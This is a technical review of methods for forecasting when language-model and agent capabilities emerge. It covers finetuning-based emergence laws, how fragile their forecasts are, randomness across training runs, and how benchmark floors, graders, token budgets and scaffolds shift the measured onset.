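According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of industry figures from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a little faster than the fourfold assumed earlier. At fivefold growth, a fourfold lead is worth about ten months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four- to sixfold, which puts the fourfold lead at nine to twelve months. The four leads in the table come to between five and eleven months, and the stricter 1.3-fold lead on GSM8K comes to two months.

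Compute growth may slow. Part of it has come from training runs becoming about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and the other sources of growth continued, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a fourfold lead would last thirteen months.

All these figures assume that the forecaster starts from a frontier model and that finetuning takes no time. The leads are also short compared with those possible once scores have begun to rise. Snell and colleagues say their leads fall far short of the thousandfold gap over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding scores. At fivefold growth a year, that gap would equal more than four years.

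### How easily the forecasts break

Snell and colleagues also refitted the law with various parts of the data left out, and these results are the most informative for anyone who wants to use the method. The table shows how far some of the resulting forecasts were from the true onset, in nats, with failures in bold.

| Left out of the fit | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
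| Nothing | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| Two smallest data amounts | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.087 | **0.634** |
| Three smallest data amounts | 0.005 | 0.001 | **0.988** | **1.513** |
| Two largest data amounts | 0.005 | **1.017** | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Second random sample at each size | 0.006 | **0.244** | **1.557** | **0.179** |
| First random sample at each size | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Last checkpoint | 0.069 | 0.043 | **0.985** | 0.026 |
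| Last two checkpoints | 0.087 | 0.076 | **0.102** | **0.165** |
| Last three checkpoints | **0.110** | **0.664** | **0.616** | **2.217** |

Small training sets matter on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, as expected. On MMLU, however, removing the two largest sets ruined the fit. Late checkpoints matter on every task, and on CommonsenseQA the forecast failed when just the last one was removed.

The rows for the random samples are the most worrying. All four forecasts succeed when only the second of the two draws at each size is used, but three of the four fail when only the first is used. The two rows differ only in which examples were drawn for the training sets, so a team that made a single draw at each size might have published either result.

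Across all reported variants, 26 of 71 refits on reduced data missed by more than 0.1 nats. Some of these refits are harsh tests that leave very little data to fit. But the failures were spread unevenly, with two on GSM8K, five on MMLU, nine on CoLA and ten on CommonsenseQA. The full forecast for CommonsenseQA was off by only 0.003 nats, but that accuracy must be partly luck, because more than half of the CommonsenseQA refits failed.

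Many of the worst failures would be easy to spot. An error of 1.5 nats on CoLA puts the predicted onset either at 3.3 nats, where existing checkpoints plainly score at the floor, or at 0.3 nats, which no model is likely to reach. The smaller failures are more dangerous because they look plausible. With only the first random sample, the MMLU forecast missed by 0.244 nats. 90% of the sampled forecasts missed by between 0.223 and 0.489 nats, and a forecaster could not have told from that interval that anything was wrong.

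A forecaster can do this kind of refitting without knowing the true onset, by leaving out each sample, checkpoint and data amount in turn and checking how far the forecast moves. The GSM8K forecast would have moved little, while the CommonsenseQA forecast would have moved by a nat or more. These shifts would have been a better guide than the intervals to how far to trust each forecast.

### The forecast for APPS

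The four benchmarks are easy by the standards of later models, so Snell and colleagues also tried a harder one, APPS, which consists of programming problems, many of them from competitions. A program has to pass the tests that come with its problem. With two worked examples in the prompt and one attempt at each problem, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models each solved two of the 5,000 test problems (0.04%), and the 70-billion-parameter model solved eight (0.16%).

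Snell and colleagues finetuned all three models on the full training set and on random subsets as small as 1/256 of the problems. They sampled whole problems, keeping every solution to each, since APPS often includes several. Finetuning moved the onset on APPS too, so the effect was not limited to easy tasks or to models with 3 billion parameters. This was the main thing they wanted to find out.

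The fitted law put the prompted onset at a loss of 1.361 nats, about 0.14 below that of the 70B model. On the LLaMA 2 scaling curve, a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach this loss. The 90% interval is 244 to 509 billion with MCMC and 225 to 830 billion with the bootstrap. If the larger model were also trained on 2 trillion tokens, it would need 4.6 times the compute of the 70B model, which is slightly more than the longest lead in the backtest. With the same number of tokens, a model at the top of the bootstrap interval would need almost twelve times the compute of the 70B model.

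The APPS forecast also calls for caution because it is fitted to only three models, the smallest number that works at all. When Snell and colleagues used only the last three OpenLLaMA checkpoints, the forecast failed on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA and succeeded on the other two benchmarks. Three checkpoints spaced further apart did better, failing in two cases out of eight. The LLaMA 2 models are well spaced, so the APPS forecast is probably more like those from the widely spaced checkpoints, but the backtest does not show that a three-model fit is reliable.

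Nobody has checked the forecast, and probably nobody can, because it concerns a larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same data, and Meta never released one. Meta's later Llama 3.1 405B is about the right size, but it was trained on different and far more text, and the two OpenLLaMA series showed that different data can move the onset. Snell and colleagues also point out that LLaMA 2 may have been trained on unusually little code, so other models of its size could well reach the onset sooner. The forecast therefore shows that the method can be applied to a hard task, but not whether it gives the right answer. Snell and colleagues were even less confident about agents, which have to combine many skills.

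### Why finetuning moves the onset

How reliable such an extrapolation is depends partly on what finetuning does to a model, which is poorly understood. In the MMLU tests by Snell and colleagues, changing the model's parameters moved the onset, but adding examples to the prompt or training a prefix did not. The trained prefix did improve the scores of models past the onset, so the training had some effect. Low-rank finetuning was enough to move the onset even at rank 1, where the change to each weight matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

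The evidence is incomplete because Snell and colleagues couldn't train longer prefixes stably and didn't try prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which might still move the onset.

They suggest two possible explanations. Finetuning might speed up a change inside the model that more pretraining would have caused anyway. Or the small model might already have the skill but not show it until it is finetuned.

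How finetuning works matters for forecasting. If it speeds up the change that pretraining would have produced, extrapolating towards no finetuning makes sense, because the finetuned and prompted models go through the same process at different speeds. If it surfaces a latent skill, the forecast is about when a few examples in a prompt become enough to bring the skill out. Someone with a better way of eliciting the skill could then get it from a weaker model, earlier than forecast, which would be a serious error for a dangerous ability.

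The rank-1 result fits the latent-skill account better, because such a small change seems to leave little room for learning a skill from scratch. But if finetuning only surfaces a skill that is already there, a handful of examples ought to be enough, and in these experiments the onset kept moving as the training sets grew into the thousands. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) suggest a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which is that small models may have the capacity for a task but see too little of it in pretraining. In that case, finetuning supplies the missing data, and the onset would depend heavily on what the next pretraining corpus contained.

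Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Transformers, the standard design for language models, have attention heads, which determine how much weight each token gives to the ones before it. In small Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues found the first checkpoint that could do a simple task, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. They then took the checkpoint before it, which failed, and replaced the attention patterns of up to sixteen heads with those from the later checkpoint, leaving all the parameters unchanged. The earlier model's probability of giving the right token rose most of the way to the later model's level.

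So the model already had most of what the task required and lacked only the right pattern of attention. This is close to the latent-skill account and would explain why a small update can be enough. But the experiment didn't involve finetuning, the two checkpoints were at most a thousand training steps apart, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. A skill can be nearly complete just before it appears and still not have been latent in the much weaker models that a forecaster has to use.

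### Luck in the pretraining run

Baherwani and colleagues also examined ten versions of each Pythia model with different random starting points. Versions of the same size learned the number task at widely different points in training, and some of the smallest models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten versions learned it at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

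These tasks are very simple, but Zhao and colleagues found something similar on MMLU. Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so they took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a public model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not produce an answer in the required format. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25%, the level of guessing, or better. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or more, whereas all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached the level of guessing or better.

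Zhao and colleagues found the same split when they measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy. Loss on the training text varied smoothly across the 80 runs, without a split. This complicates the use of pretraining loss as the method's scale axis, because two models with similar pretraining loss may differ completely in the ability.

Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on Basque text, once with 20% English mixed in and once without. The two models ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque. But the model trained with some English jumped by eight percentage points on a set of multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the other never made a similar jump. Snell and colleagues had warned that an emergence law might not carry over to models with a different architecture or training method.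 This experiment suggests that changing the data mixture alone can also stop a law from carrying over.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues closely resembles one column of the grid of finetuning runs that the emergence law is fitted to, with the share of MMLU questions in place of the amount of data. If finetuned models near the onset fall into two groups by chance, having only one or two runs per cell can put the elbow in the wrong place. This may partly explain why Snell and colleagues got good forecasts from one random sample and bad ones from the other, although they did not test for it.

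The model whose ability is being forecast also varies from one training run to another. If half of all training runs at a certain scale would have the ability, a forecast that the next model will have it is wrong half the time, however well the law fits. The backtest has the same problem, because the true onsets rest on one run with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, and a second pair might have given somewhat different values. An error of 0.041 nats on MMLU could come from the law or from the particular runs, and there is no way to tell which.

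There are reasons to think this problem is limited. The 3B, 7B and 13B OpenLLaMA models came from separate runs, and at equal loss they scored about the same on all four benchmarks, which would be unlikely if the scores depended mostly on luck. A benchmark that draws on many skills should also average out some of the randomness in each. Van der Wal and colleagues compared training runs with different random starting points and, according to Barez and colleagues, found that abilities mostly appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. The problem is greatest when a whole benchmark depends on one skill, as the Qwen models' MMLU scores depended on the answer format.

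Forecasters could measure some of this variation. Small models take little enough compute to train several times, and the ten versions of each small Pythia model are already public. Fitting a separate emergence law to each version would show how much the forecast changes with the random starting point. The forecast could then have an interval that includes at least some of the variation due to chance, though this would provide little information about how much a single very large run might differ from the average.

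## Deciding what counts as onset on an agentic benchmark

A forecast of onset on a multiple-choice exam needs to specify little more than the exam. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets, so the same model can score at the floor under one set of rules and above it under another. A forecaster who sets these rules after seeing the results can make almost any forecast come true. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2024) defines emergence as a property of a model, a task, a metric and a prompt taken together, and a definition for agents has to include these rules as well.

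### The score for doing nothing

Most agentic benchmarks have a floor near zero, but some don't. τ-bench tests customer-service agents that look up and change records. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and these tasks count as solved if the database is unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that they make up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section. An agent that returns nothing passes all of them, so it scores 38% on the airline section, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

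Such a floor conflicts with the flat-then-sloping curve in the emergence law, because scores could fall before they rise as models improve. A very weak model whose commands all fail leaves the database untouched and gets 38%. A slightly better model starts making changes, gets some of them wrong and loses points that the weaker model got by changing nothing.

The first step in using a benchmark is to score an empty attempt. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) makes this a condition for trusting any metric, because in its tests of moving database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, an empty submission outscored the real agent on every headline metric published until then. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web-service workflows, checks each subtask's grader in three ways: a blank attempt must fail, the reference solution must pass, and the same solution with corrupted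 evidence must fail.

Other strategies also score above zero without any skill. An agent that copies the whole τ-bench database into its reply passes 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail ones. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, measures its floor with a script that presses random valid keys, which scored 0.184 on one level.

Where the free tasks can be listed, it is best to remove them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty trajectory passes five of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, and without those five the do-nothing floor is zero. Where the floor comes from guessing, a forecaster can rescale the scores, as *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) does:

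$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, $b$ is the trivial baseline's score and $a$ is the highest possible score. This rescaling puts the floor at zero on average but doesn't remove the noise from guessing.

Broken tasks cause the opposite error. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. If no model can pass a task, scores on it stay flat regardless of the models' ability.

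### Why the rise looks sharp

The earlier calculation for an answer of many tokens also applies to a task of many steps. If a task has 30 independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$, and failing any step fails the whole task, the chance of success is $p^{30}$.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 74% |

When per-step accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the error rate halves, and the score on a test of 100 tasks probably rises from zero to about four. Halving the error rate again, which takes accuracy to 0.95, raises the score to 21.

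Agents that can repair their errors succeed more often than this. An agent that goes wrong at one step in ten but repairs half of its errors has the same chance of success as one that is 95% reliable at each step, which is 21% rather than the 4% it would have without repairs. It is less clear how often agents repair their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 trajectories in which agents seldom noticed their own errors and often could not recover after the first one. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered when they got an explicit error message, but they lost track of details when nothing prompted them. If recovery and single-step reliability both improve with scale, the onset will be sharper than the table suggests.

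Wan and colleagues tested the independence assumption with 19 models, whose average pass rate on single subtasks was 93%. Multiplying each model's single-subtask rates predicted an average pass rate of 41% on chains of 20 subtasks, but the actual rate was 74%. One reason is that the grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that result depends on. The other is that a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones too.

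The product can also be too high. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) gave two open models the same task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that every extra minute a task would take a human adds the same risk of failure, which is the continuous version of $p^{N}$. Ord later withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in favour of a risk that falls during the task. Zhao proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't establish that the risk falls, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Compounding explains why a score can stay near zero and then climb fast, but it is too crude to predict where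 onset will occur.

### What a zero can rule out

If a model's true success rate is $q$, it fails $n$ independent tasks in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives a $q$ of roughly $3/n$, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with a score of zero. After 100 failures the true rate could be as high as 3%, and after 500 as high as 0.6%. In the 30-step example, these rates correspond to a reliability per step of 0.89 and 0.84. Using more tasks therefore makes it possible to detect the onset in a weaker model.

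Five runs on each of 100 tasks provide much less information than one run on each of 500, because an agent's runs on the same task tend to end the same way. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent. Wan and colleagues made a similar correction for 18 chains that none of their 19 models passed. If each model counts as one trial, up to 14.6% of comparable models might still pass such a chain at least once in five attempts. But the 19 models came from only about seven separate training pipelines, and counting pipelines instead raises the limit to 34.8%.

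A single success can also mislead because the grader may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, without a correct patch. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeds in at least two independent runs. If guessing solves 6% of tasks on average, a model has to solve at least 11 of 100 for its score to be significantly better than guessing at the 5% level.

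The detection rule must also be able to detect an onset. O'Brien and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of four code models and would have called an ability emergent if the scores missed the line by more than 0.10 on average. They set this threshold before testing, using simulated curves. In their bug-fixing example, the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1%, and they concluded that the ability was not emergent. But with those four model sizes, even a jump from zero to 80% in the largest model would miss the line by only 0.096 and so count as predictable growth. A forecaster should test a threshold on invented results with the actual model sizes before relying on it.

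### Measuring rates below the visible floor

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure very low success rates by drawing more samples. Their procedure, PassUntil, draws answers to a question until $r$ of them pass, with $r$ set to 1 or 2, and estimates the success rate as $r/K$, where $K$ is the number of draws. They cap $K$ at about 100,000, so they can detect rates near one in 100,000.

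Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used their tiny success rates to predict the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The prediction and the result were both 5.99%. On a task of naming films from emoji, the same method predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%.

The method requires tasks on which guessing scores zero, and even then it can fail. On three of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples. On the other five, improvement sped up as the models grew, so fitting the standard curve to small models would have predicted too late a rise. The need to succeed at several steps doesn't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the standard curve, improvement on the whole task slows with scale when plotted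 on that curve's axes, because the hardest step increasingly determines the overall success rate.

Stopping at the first success also biases the estimate upward. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and $K$ is the number of attempts made, $1/K$ averages about 0.7%, seven times too high, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. Continuing until $r$ successes, with $r$ fixed in advance at two or more, and using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ removes the bias.

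The main obstacle to measuring very low success rates on agentic tasks is cost. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that its runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, 100,000 runs on one task would cost about $1 million. The small models in a finetuning forecast are much cheaper to run, so measuring success rates as low as one in 1,000 on a few dozen tasks may be affordable.

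Splitting a task into milestones makes it possible to put a low upper limit on the success rate with fewer runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses a test by Phuong and colleagues, who started each of two models ten times from a prepared state at each of four milestones. Both models failed every run. Phuong and colleagues combined the four results into an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given a limit of about 9% by the same kind of calculation. However, an agent that starts from the beginning may never reach states like the prepared ones, or may reach better ones. Højmark and colleagues found that milestone estimates can be lower than the real success rate.

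Giving partial credit for milestones can also measure something other than the ability. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, counted one type of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database had never executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5%. In APIFlow-Bench, 77% of the failed runs on 20-subtask chains had brought the system to the correct final state and then delivered a wrong or incomplete answer. Credit for reaching that state would have made these runs look successful. Milestones are useful for finding where models fail, but a forecast based on them predicts when models will reach the milestones, not when they will be able to complete the task.

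### How the rules move the onset

The choice of scaffold can determine whether a weak model scores above zero. τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, one of which ends the attempt when the model writes a malformed tool command, while another lets the attempt continue.

The token budget, which limits how much text an agent may read and write in one attempt, can matter just as much. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one model passed 1 of 48 runs that required building a circuit simulation with 115,000 output tokens. It had used up the budget before writing anything. On two of the tasks, it passed one of eight runs under that limit and all four runs when the limit was doubled, even though the instructions still stated the old limit. The samples are small, but on these tasks the model went from mostly failing to passing every run without any change in its parameters.

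An agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled human longer, so even a large fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete a simulated network attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours until the model had at least 30 million tokens.

Success on an agentic test often rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues try to explain this pattern from the results on individual tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling adds the same amount, that amount is about 5.4 percentage points, and halving the budget from 2 million tokens would take the score to zero. The same model would then count as pre-onset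 at 1 million tokens and post-onset at 2 million.

A larger token budget doesn't always raise scores much, since extra tokens don't help once a model has run out of useful things to try. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on several benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of security tasks.

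Forecasting is also harder because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A token budget at which the small models' scores have stopped rising may still cut off the larger model whose onset is being forecast. Jorgensen and colleagues also find that it is hard to predict from older models which additional tasks a new model will be able to solve.

Extra attempts raise scores too. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a model solved 50% of 500 software tasks with five attempts per task and 60% with ten. If every task had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 75%, so retries help mostly with tasks that the model can already sometimes do. Letting an agent submit several answers within one attempt also raises scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that it added 12.7 points when the agent got no feedback on its earlier answers and 16.0 when the grader helped by telling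 it whether each was correct.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets and reporting scores over a range of them. If the evaluator records how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget. It also helps to report how many failures ended at the limit, though a model that hits the limit may have been stuck long before.

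### A specification for the forecast

The following invented example covers what a forecaster should write down before finetuning the first model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Prompted models from one named family, with five examples in the prompt |
| Tasks | A fixed list of 500 with verified solutions, none of which an empty attempt passes |
| Success | All hidden tests pass, with no partial credit |
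| Scaffold | One fixed version, including its tools and its handling of malformed commands |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per run, counting input and output, with fixed limits on turns and time |
| Attempts | One run per task and one submission per run, without feedback from the grader |
| Event | At least 10 of the 500 tasks solved |
| Forecast | The pretraining loss at which the event occurs, measured on a named text, with a 90% interval |

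Luck has little effect on whether a model reaches the threshold of ten. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 0.6% has about one chance in a thousand of reaching it, and a model with a rate of 4% has less than a 1% chance of missing it.

Ten successes give a score of 2%, which the fitted curve reaches slightly after its elbow. At 50 points per nat, the forecaster therefore has to subtract 0.04 nats from the loss at the elbow. Reliable performance would need a separate forecast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete 50% of the time.

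## Choosing the small models and checking that they can act at all

The forecaster next chooses which small models to finetune. The models should score at the floor when prompted, because otherwise the onset has already happened. But they must also be capable enough for finetuning to raise their scores above the floor. On an agentic benchmark, this requires basic agent capability, which means the model can produce valid actions, use the results and continue for several steps, even if it never finishes a task.

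### Why basic capability is necessary

Snell and colleagues' method assumes this, though they don't list it as a condition, since they rely on the smallest training sets that still lift some checkpoint above the floor. Work on training agents states this more directly. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports that carefully chosen trajectories bring out agentic abilities efficiently when a model already understands code and can use tools. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes small models that run on users' own devices, also says that agent training depends on reasoning, coding and problem-solving skills from pretraining.

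Part of the reason is statistical. If every finetuned model scores zero, any emergence law that puts all the onsets beyond the best checkpoint fits the data perfectly, and many such laws give very different forecasts. In the earlier invented example, the checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 nats needed about 88 examples to leave the floor. Under the same law, a checkpoint at 2.3 nats needs about 1,200, one at 2.5 about 4,300, and one at 3.0 about 57,000. If the models are too weak, the forecaster runs out of finetuning examples before seeing any success. Getting one model off the floor isn't enough either, because a single checkpoint can't locate the onset.

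The other reason is that narrow finetuning may bring out skills a model has without supplying the ones it lacks. Snell and colleagues are cautious about agents for this reason, and they cite a finding that finetuning on many tasks at once with limited data often does little for general ability. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues write that long tasks depend on many interwoven skills, and hypothesize that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie them.

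A model could satisfy the statistical condition and still be unsuitable, for example because it can't keep track of what it has already tried. A few hundred example repairs might teach it to format commands and imitate common one-line fixes, and it would then solve some of the easiest tasks. The forecaster could fit an onset to these results, but that onset would show how quickly models learn easy repairs, while the larger model's onset might depend on the ability to keep track of past attempts.

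Finetuning does at least raise some fairly small models' scores well above zero. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) lists two finetuned 7-billion-parameter models that solve 15.2% and 22.8% of SWE-bench Verified. In the paper's own tests, 8B models gained more from agent finetuning than 32B models did.

### How a model can act and still score zero

A model that can handle single steps but not whole tasks has basic agent capability but is still pre-onset. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 public models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 30 small tasks in six tiers. Every task uses the same eight tools and an invented database, so changes to websites or outside software can't affect the scores. Each tier adds one demand, from following instructions without tools to planning under constraints that last for many steps. The table gives the percentage of runs that each of eight models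 passed.

| Model | No tools | One tool | Two tools in sequence | Branching on a result | Combining sources | Long plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGemma 0.27B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76 | 69 | 40 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Granite 4 3B | 84 | 80 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80 | 76 | 64 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
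| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 96 | 72 | 36 | 9 | 0 |

Eleven of the 16 models never passed a run in the hardest tier. Ten of them passed between 44% and 96% of the single-tool runs, so they could act but had not yet begun to succeed at long plans. The eleventh, FunctionGemma, failed every run. Each tier has only five tasks, which Karmakar and Chatterjee reworded and repeated to get 125 runs per model. These zeros are therefore weaker evidence than 125 independent failures would be.

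Some of the zeros also have a simple cause. On one of the long tasks, Ministral 3 8B carried out the right steps but wrote its answer as ordinary text instead of calling the tool that submits it. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added an instruction to call that tool, its score rose from zero out of five to five out of five. The same instruction did not help four other models, which failed before they had anything to submit.

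On real software, too, a model can take mostly valid steps and still fail most tasks. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran checkpoints of their own 30-billion-parameter base model on SWE-bench Verified. At the end of the second of five pretraining stages, 97% of its tool calls were valid and 36% of its attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the code, but only 10% solved the task. Even if a single invalid call ruined an attempt, an agent making 30 calls would make no invalid ones about 40% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Invalid calls alone therefore can't explain the 10% success rate, and the model often made valid calls that were the wrong actions for the task.

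### The cost in warning time

The requirement limits how early anyone can make a forecast. Suppose basic agent capability first appears in models trained with 1 unit of compute, and onset on a benchmark comes at 16 units. Nobody can make a forecast before the 1-unit model exists. If a usable fit also needs models at 2 and 4 units, the lead in compute falls from 16-fold to fourfold. At the fivefold annual growth in compute that Epoch AI reports, the warning time falls from about 21 months to about ten.

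The distance between the two points depends on the benchmark. In *AgentFloor*, Qwen3 0.6B passed 39% of the two-tool runs, while a model from the same family with over fifty times as many parameters scored zero on long plans. That gap leaves plenty of room for a forecast, but on easier tasks it can close quickly. *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding* (2026) describes a simple code-editing test on which every model that ran comfortably on its author's laptop scored zero in December 2025. By September 2026, an 8B model called Granite 4.2 could do a simpler version of the test eight times out of ten. Progress at a given model size comes from better training, which a lead measured in compute doesn't include.

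### Testing planning and action with exam questions

Testing a base model for agent skill is awkward because most scaffolds require a model that follows instructions and a prescribed format. A base model only continues text, so it may write malformed actions even when it can work out a good next step.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by turning successful trajectories into multiple-choice and short completion questions. For a planning question about fixing a bug, the model is given the trajectory up to some step and chooses the best next step. The wrong options come from later in the same trajectory, so they are sensible steps taken at the wrong time. For an action question, the model must write the exact next command. Other questions test narrower skills, such as finding the faulty code or choosing a working patch. There are 3,727 questions on software and 2,255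 on web research, most with three worked examples in the prompt.

Across a set of public models, APTBench scores tracked the SWE-bench Verified scores of the models' instruction-following versions much more closely than general benchmarks did. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 spanned 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, so MMLU scores in that range are a poor guide to agent skill. But most of the models in these comparisons scored from around 20% to over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, well past the point where agentic ability first appears, so the correlation doesn't establish that APTBench scores predict which models scoring at or near zero will respond to finetuning.

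Qin and colleagues also infer from APTBench that agent skill needs a minimum model size, but the evidence for this is weak. On the software questions, Qwen3's 1.7B, 4B and 8B base models averaged 24.3%, 38.8% and 41.6%. About 70% of the improvement from 1.7B to 4B comes from two of the eight question types, both multiple-choice questions about installing software. Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM3 3B scored no better than Qwen3 1.7B, within about two points of it. Training data probably matters more than size, as Qin and colleagues conclude from the gaps between models of similar size. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) supports this with a 2B model, trained on agent data, that comes close to Qwen3 4B on APTBench.

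The averages can mislead in other ways too. Guessing scores 25% on the bug-finding questions, and all 14 models scored between 22% and 34%, so these questions hardly separate weak models from strong ones. GLM-4.5 scored exactly zero on writing the next command in a bug fix, probably because of a format error, since a smaller model from the same family scored 27% and GLM-4.5's instruction-following version does very well on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster should read the planning and action scores separately and check the raw answers before rejecting a model over a zero.

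### Running base models as agents

The later work by Qin and colleagues runs base models on whole tasks instead of using an exam format. Their method, ASAP, presents an agent's work as a document for the model to continue. Each task begins with three steps from another model's trajectory, which show the format and some of the code but not the solution. The model then writes its own thoughts and commands, and the scaffold runs them. If the model tries to submit without editing anything, or keeps repeating a command, it gets one hint, and a second lapse ends the attempt.

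The table gives the percentage of tasks solved per attempt, averaged over eight runs. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions that require searching. In the model names, "A3B" means about 3 billion parameters are active for each token.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
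|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |

Switching from the SWE-agent scaffold to OpenHands on the same tasks raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 11 points and nearly halved Qwen3-30B-A3B's, although the models' overall order changed little. The text format mattered even more. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 33% with ASAP's mixture of plain headings and tags, but 4% when every step had to be in JSON. A change of format could easily take a weaker model from a few percent to zero.

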